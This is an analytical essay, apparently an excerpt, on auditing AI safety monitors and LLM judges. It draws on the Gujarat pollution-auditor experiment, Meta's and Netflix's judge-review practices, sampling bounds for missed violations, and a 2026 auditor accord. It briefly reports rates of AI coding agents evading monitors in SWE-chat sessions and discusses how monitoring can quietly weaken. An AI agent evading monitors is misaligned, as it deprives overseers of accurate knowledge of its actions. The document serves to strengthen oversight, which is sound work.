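The bottom row offers a rough check on false positives. Its rate rounds to 0.0%, so the judge found at most one case of severe monitor evasion in 3,671 sessions. If the judge wrongly flagged SWE-chat sessions at that rate, only one or two of the roughly 95 cases there would be false positives. However, the SWE-chat sessions may be more confusing, for example if it is harder to tell what the user had authorised.

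There is no similar check for missed cases. Zhang refined the rubrics with particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases, so the judges may have missed some real ones. If they caught only half, the true rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat would be close to 4%.

One aim of the study was to make it possible to track whether misconduct becomes more or less common. This will work only if the judges stay the same or Transluce runs each new version on the old sessions. Otherwise, as in the ten-round example, a fall in the judges' recall could look like an improvement in the agents' behaviour.

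## Tests of independent auditing, blind review and random sampling

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk report and could have vetoed the result. Companies that hire their own auditors usually have some such power. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when companies lose that power. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change who chose, paid and checked the auditors of several hundred factories.

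### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely had good enough information to use the audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings.

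The experiment covered 473 factories and ran through 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed with the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

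Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of factories in both groups. The table shows the approximate share of readings, across all pollutants, that were within the legal limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' readings | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Reports on dust and soot had been especially suspicious under the old system, when auditors put 73% of readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and the colleges found only 19% there. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Under the reform, auditors still put 39% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there, so some false reporting continued.

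In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Comparisons within the same firm showed more honest reporting at factories under the reformed system, so better audit firms don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

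### Four changes at once

Every factory in the reformed group got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show which ones worked. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A factory that still chose its auditor could favor one known for leniency, even if someone repeated a few readings. An auditor who got a fixed fee and didn't expect a repeat visit could take a bribe, or keep the fee and invent the readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

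There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. When those payments began, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, and the number of audit firms in the reformed system also grew that year, from 18 to 27, so newly recruited firms might account for part of the rise.

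The repeat readings probably deterred some cheating too. If each visit independently had a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who faked readings at ten factories would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once. But the deterrent depends on the penalty for getting caught, and the researchers had announced none in the first year.

A company that copied only one part, such as paying outside reviewers a flat fee, couldn't cite Gujarat as evidence that this would work.

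### From chimneys to transcripts

The closest match in AI is an outside firm that a developer hires to check its models. Such a firm also wants its contract renewed. An AI auditor has no contract to lose, but the company that runs it chooses its model, prompt and flagging threshold. Instead of looking for a lenient firm, the company can try several versions of its AI auditor and keep the one that raises the fewest flags.

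Transcripts are easier to recheck than factories in one respect, because a stored transcript stays the same and a second reviewer can judge exactly what the first one saw. A factory can run its filters only on the day of a visit. But the colleges in Gujarat measured a physical quantity with standard instruments, whereas judging whether an agent's shortcut broke a rule depends on the rubric and the reader. A second AI model may also make the same mistake as the first.

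This makes paying for accuracy riskier, because a bonus for matching a second reader who is often wrong rewards shared mistakes. The Gujarat formula also averaged the differences between the two sets of readings, so a reading that was too high could cancel one that was too low. An AI company should avoid this, because a reviewer scored this way could wrongly confirm ten flags, wrongly overturn ten others, and still get a perfect score.

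The results may also depend on the regulator's power. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than the cleaning. An honest report on an AI company might have less effect if nobody who received it could impose a penalty.

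### Labelling before seeing the verdict

Two companies have described how they keep AI judges in agreement with human reviewers in everyday use. Both systems handle large volumes of AI output and changing standards, though neither looks for misconduct by AI agents.

At Meta, AI agents answer customers on behalf of merchants. AI judges decide whether each conversation succeeded and, if it failed, whether the agent made a mistake or the merchant hadn't supplied the necessary information. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* describes a review process in which a person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. The label stands if it matches the judge's; otherwise, another reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a small group of experts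 can overrule them.

The first reviewer labels each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, so the verdict can't anchor them, and agreement between the two is better evidence than it was in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. But the reviewer who settles disagreements isn't blind, and may be too easily persuaded by a well-written explanation. Cases that the judge and the first reviewer both get wrong don't go to that reviewer. Suppose the judge misses 20% of violations and the first reviewer misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 2% of violations, but that could rise to 10% if they find the same cases difficult. Only the audit can catch these, so its sample should include cases on which the judge and the first reviewer agreed.

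Meta scores its judges by their net detection rate, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. It is also the number that earlier estimates of the base rate divided by:

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{false-positive rate} + \text{net detection rate} \times \text{base rate}$$

The monitor in the first example has a net detection rate of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If its error rates stay the same and the violation rate rises by 4 percentage points, the share of cases it flags rises by only 3 points.

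Meta's judges had been in use for over a year when auditors first measured this rate on live conversations. For mistakes by the agent, it was −0.022, no better than guessing, even though tests of the individual components had looked acceptable. By the final audit it had risen to 0.550, compared with 0.611 for people working with the judges' help. The judges were better than those people at spotting missing business information, scoring 0.686 against 0.553.

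Combining people and judges also seemed to help. The combined process correctly assessed whether one agent had completed its tasks 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the judges alone and 68% for people alone. However, the results have no margins of error, and Meta was changing its guidelines, judges and reviewer training at the same time. It also didn't compare blind labels with labels from people who had seen the verdict, so the evidence for blind labelling still comes from the experiments on anchoring.

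### A weekly sample at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges that check short messages telling Netflix members why they might like a title. If a judge rejects a message, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and can try again up to three times. Netflix drops the message if every attempt fails.

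Each week people rate about 300 messages, drawn in fixed proportions from those the judge accepted at once, those it accepted after revision and those Netflix dropped. The sample favours new titles, where the judge is most likely to encounter unfamiliar material.

At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix scores the judge and each rater against that verdict and raises an alert unless

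$$\text{judge's score} \ge \text{raters' average score} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation of raters' scores}$$

This acceptance band widens when the raters disagree, so the judge doesn't fail just because a week's messages were unusually hard. Suppose three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge needs at least 80%. If they score 95%, 80% and 65%, the average is 80% and the standard deviation is 15 points, so the judge needs only 50%. A company that used this rule for an AI auditor would hold it to the lowest standard on the cases its reviewers understood least. A fixed minimum would prevent that but bring back some false alerts in difficult weeks.

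During a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the judge stayed within the band on every measure, including on new titles, and Netflix never had to retune it. That is reassuring about those five weeks, in which people would have rated about 1,500 messages, but an alarm that was too insensitive would also have produced no alerts. Netflix could test the alarm by running a deliberately weakened judge on the same samples and measuring how much worse it has to get before it triggers an alert. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the retuning process has never had to respond to a live alert, and that their experiments lasted months, not years.

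The weekly reviews were useful even when there was no alert. Raters found messages that met every criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up comedians who shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. These problems didn't necessarily lower the judge's scores, because the criteria themselves were flawed.

### Can a renewed reference set drift?

When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. Netflix also adds each weekly sample to the examples it uses to tune the judges. Both practices keep the system up to date, but they also allow the judges and the standard for testing them to shift together. If the new guidelines are more lenient, the judges and the raters can still agree as closely as before.

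A simple model shows how much movement a renewed reference set can hide. Suppose that each month reviewers become one percentage point more likely to excuse a real violation. The company also replaces a random tenth of its reference set each month with cases that those reviewers have just labelled. Let *k* be the monthly shift, ρ the share replaced, and *g* the gap between the reviewers' current standard and the average standard in the set. Then

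$$g_{t+1} = (1-\rho)(g_t + k), \qquad g^* = \frac{(1-\rho)\,k}{\rho}$$

where *g\** is the level at which the gap settles. With these figures, it is 9 points. After three years the reviewers' standard has moved by 36 points, but a comparison with the reference set would show a shift of about 9. If the company replaced the whole set every month, the comparison would show no shift at all.

A frozen set doesn't have this problem, but it becomes outdated, as the Zelle example showed. Companies therefore need both kinds. Meta keeps a fixed set, aligned with experts' judgments, for testing new versions of its judges, and updates other sets using audited disagreements. A company can connect the two by having some reviewers label new cases under last year's guidelines and others label the same cases under this year's. The difference between their labels estimates how much the written standard has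 changed, including for kinds of cases that the old set lacks.

In Meta's audit, both people and judges improved for a long period, until the human labels agreed with the auditors' labels on every measure. Meta's researchers interpret this as a loss of measurement, not as perfection, and say that nobody should report a human score after that point. A company that saw only the agreement rate would have taken the full agreement as good news. The researchers don't give a cause, but the auditors might have started to confirm labels they could see, or the two sets of labels might no longer have been separate.

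### Reading what the monitor passed

To find out how many violations a monitor is missing in today's traffic, someone has to read a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. Blind labels and a good reference set can't show this. For a similar reason, Stripe lets through some randomly chosen payments that it would otherwise block. Banks' below-threshold tests are narrower, covering only cases that nearly raised an alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring, along with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

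Often the sample will contain no violations, and its size then determines how reassuring that is. Let *p* be the share of unflagged cases that are violations. If the company reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

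$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of unflagged cases are violations, a company would have to read 600 of them (3 ÷ 0.005) and find no violations. At ten minutes each, that takes 100 hours.

Recall may be low even if a clean sample shows that at most 0.5% of unflagged transcripts contain violations. In the first example, the monitor catches 80 violations and leaves 9,425 transcripts unflagged. Half a percent of those is about 47, so a clean sample would show only that recall is at least 63%. If a company had 100 confirmed violations and a million unflagged transcripts, the same clean sample would be compatible with 5,000 missed violations and a recall of 2%. The rarer violations are, the more transcripts the company has to read to put a useful lower limit on recall.

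A reasonably good monitor can also fail this test. The one in the example misses 20 violations, or about 0.2% of its unflagged transcripts, which is well within the limit. But a random sample of 600 of those transcripts would include at least one of the 20 about 73% of the time. With one violation in the sample, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.79%. The company could then read more transcripts, but it should plan for this in advance. If the true rate were 0.5%, a company that kept drawing new samples would have a 40% chance of getting one with no violations within ten attempts. The company should therefore record every sample in the log, including those with bad results.

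The formula also assumes that readers recognise every violation they see. Evans's radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare, and violations are likely to be rarest in the transcripts that a monitor has passed. If readers recognise only 70% of violations, the bound becomes

$$\frac{3}{0.7 \times 600} \approx 0.71\%$$

### Test cases that reviewers can't recognise

A company can estimate what share of violations its reviewers recognise by secretly adding cases with known answers to their work. Meta puts unannounced "golden jobs" into its reviewers' ordinary queue to measure their accuracy. It also tests reviewers against its reference sets every two weeks, and these tests led to more than 70 changes in who reviewed what. Scores that fell too low prompted investigations. After an investigation on one product, recall of failed conversations rose from 0.58 to 0.80, though Meta had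 no comparison group to show how much the investigation contributed.

Hidden cases work like the repeat readings in Gujarat, where auditors knew that the colleges would repeat some visits but not which ones. A reviewer who recognises a test may take special care with it, so the cases have to look ordinary. Out-of-date model names or dates in old transcripts would make the tests recognisable.

If a company adds many hidden test violations to a queue that has few violations, they will seem more common, and reviewers may change the very standard the test is meant to measure. Adding real violations and innocent cases in about the same proportions as the rest of the queue reduces this risk. The company should also keep the hidden cases out of its retraining data and its count of violations.

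A few hidden cases can reveal a careless reviewer but not a slow drift. Suppose a company wants to know whether its reviewers now wrongly overturn 11% of real flags instead of 5%, a change of the size the mammogram results suggested. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the company would need about 320 hidden violations before the change and another 320 after it. Few companies could test each reviewer this thoroughly, but a company could pool results across a team.

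If the team waiting to launch a product decides the right answers to the tests, reviewers will score well for sharing that team's view of what counts as a violation. The people who decide the answers should have no stake in the number of flags and should not see the monitor's verdict beforehand.

### Who approves a higher threshold

At Netflix, a retuned rubric must pass a manual review before it goes live, and the previous version stays available in case the new one causes problems. Kong and colleagues don't say who does the review or whether that person gains from fewer rejections. This matters because a signature alone isn't an adequate safeguard, as U.S. Bank's validation reports showed. None of these studies compared approval by an independent person with approval by the team burdened by flags.

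The earlier formula for bank alerts suggests how a company could divide the decision. Before any test, someone accountable for the harm from missed violations could decide how many times worse a miss is than a wasted review. The team that wants fewer flags could then propose a higher threshold, and reviewers from outside the team could read a random sample of the flags that the new threshold would remove.

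A manager could still argue for a ratio of 5 instead of 50, which would reverse the decision in the first example. But the manager would have to say openly that a missed violation matters a tenth as much as the company previously decided.

The rule should also bind the person who approves changes. Someone who never has to read a false alarm or explain a delayed launch has little reason to let the threshold rise. Reviewers could then get so many false flags that they miss real ones, as in Turan's simulation. With a ratio of 50, the company should drop a group of flags if the sample shows that only 1% are real, whatever the approver prefers.

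### Six companies and a December deadline

In the United States, the largest AI companies have agreed to bring in outside auditors. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, when they met the government's AI task force.

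By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each supposed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models. Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding.

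A deadline for hiring an auditor doesn't determine how the auditor will be paid or how independent it will be. If each company picks its own auditor, negotiates the fee and can switch auditors the next year, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's old system. The companies could instead pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign auditors from an approved list. With only six companies and perhaps few qualified firms, random assignment would be harder than it was with Gujarat's hundreds of factories, and companies might object to showing confidential work to a firm that also audits a rival. Even so, a contract with a fixed term and fee would make it harder for a company to punish an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

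Access matters as much as payment. If an auditor reads 600 transcripts that the company selected and finds no violations, the rule of 3/*n* does not apply to the rest. The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list that includes transcripts no monitor flagged. Deciding in advance who receives the results would also help. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down, whereas an auditor who reported only to the company's management would depend on management to act.

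Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so Desai has a commercial interest in stricter requirements. The question is still fair, and the researchers in Gujarat had an answer. The engineering colleges that repeated the auditors' readings belonged to a different class of auditor that never audited factories of that type, so they had no prospect of winning those factories as clients and less reason to go easy on them.
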